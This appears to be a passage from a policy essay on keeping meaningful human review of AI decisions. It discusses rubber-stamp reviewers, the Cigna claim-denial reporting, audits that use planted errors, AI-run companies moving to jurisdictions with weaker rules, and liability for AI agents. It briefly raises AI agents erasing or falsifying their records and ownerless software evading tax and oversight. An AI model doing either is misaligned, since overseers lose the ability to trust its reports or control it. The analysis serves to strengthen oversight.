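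Directors' duties do little to keep human checks in place. They allow a board to drop checks as the AI improves, which is roughly what a profitable firm would do anyway. Directors also owe these duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, so if a missing check raises profits but harms customers or strangers, a shareholder has little reason to sue.

### Reviewers who approve everything

The most serious objection to compulsory human review is that firms can satisfy it with a figurehead. One person could serve as the sole director of all 100,000 AI-run companies that Byrnes imagines. Working 2,000 hours a year, that director could give each company 72 seconds a year. Limiting how many boards one person may join would help, but even the director of a single company can sign the AI's documents without reviewing them.

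The law professor Daniel Schwarcz told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen would require a person to sign off on an AI's decision about health cover without specifying what that means. A signature may involve little review. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, published by ProPublica in 2023, reported that doctors at the insurer had signed off on refusing over 300,000 claims in two months with the help of a sorting program, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the system.

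At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 claims take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for two months. If the law accepts both as human review, a firm that reviews claims properly pays about 250 times as much for doctors' time as one that doesn't. An entrant that uses human reviewers as figureheads therefore keeps almost all its cost advantage, while official figures show an oversight level of 100%.

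Lawmakers can specify what a human review must include. Washington requires reviewers to consider each patient's clinical history, doctor's recommendation and individual circumstances, which rules out approving or denying a request in a second. In Europe, the GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, and in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score could itself be such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. A lender could not escape the rule just because an employee formally made the final choice.

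Regulators could also measure how long reviews take and how often reviewers overturn the AI. They could plant known errors among the cases, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend that firms do. Missing most of the planted errors would be stronger evidence of neglect than rarely overturning the AI, because the AI may simply be right. Regulators would need reliable records, but Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents might be able to erase or falsify their records if nobody builds systems to prevent it.

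### Moving to where the rules are weaker

LoPucki (2018) argues in *Algorithmic Entities* that governments will find it virtually impossible to stop software from controlling companies. A company can quickly and cheaply change where it is registered. Governments compete for registrations, so one that bans companies without human controllers will lose business to one that allows them. American states often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones have no human in charge. LoPucki expects such companies to do best in crime and other harmful activities, where having nobody to punish is most useful.

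His argument is strong against rules that depend on where a company is registered, such as human-director rules, but much weaker against rules that depend on where its customers are. The AI Act covers a foreign firm if people in the EU use its system's output, and an insurer can't escape Washington's law on refusals by reincorporating in another state. To escape such rules, a firm would have to give up the customers they cover, which few firms would do to save $4 a decision.

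Collecting a fine from a distant firm is harder. Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to make someone answerable. One is to require every AI agent that makes contracts to be registered to an identified person or company, which is legally responsible for what the agent does. But courts seldom hold people liable for acts they could not foresee, and owners are giving agents ever broader instructions, such as to make a million dollars. The other way is to let agents sue and be sued in their own name, if they hold assets a court can seize.

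Firms already have to register with an American state to use its courts, and the same condition could give the owners of AI agents a reason to register them. An unregistered agent could not enforce a contract, so careful businesses would avoid dealing with it. Criminals would care less, since they don't rely on courts to collect debts.

A tax on unreviewed decisions would be easier to avoid than a duty to customers, because it depends on what firms report. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* describes software that files people's tax returns and has no traceable owner. The software pays no tax on its income, so it can undercut and may gradually replace rivals whose owners are known. A tax on unreviewed decisions would widen that advantage. The article proposes giving ownership of such software to whoever first takes control of it, with a government bounty if the software isn't worth the trouble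 of capturing. The authorities could then tax and inspect the new owner, and require them to review the software's decisions.
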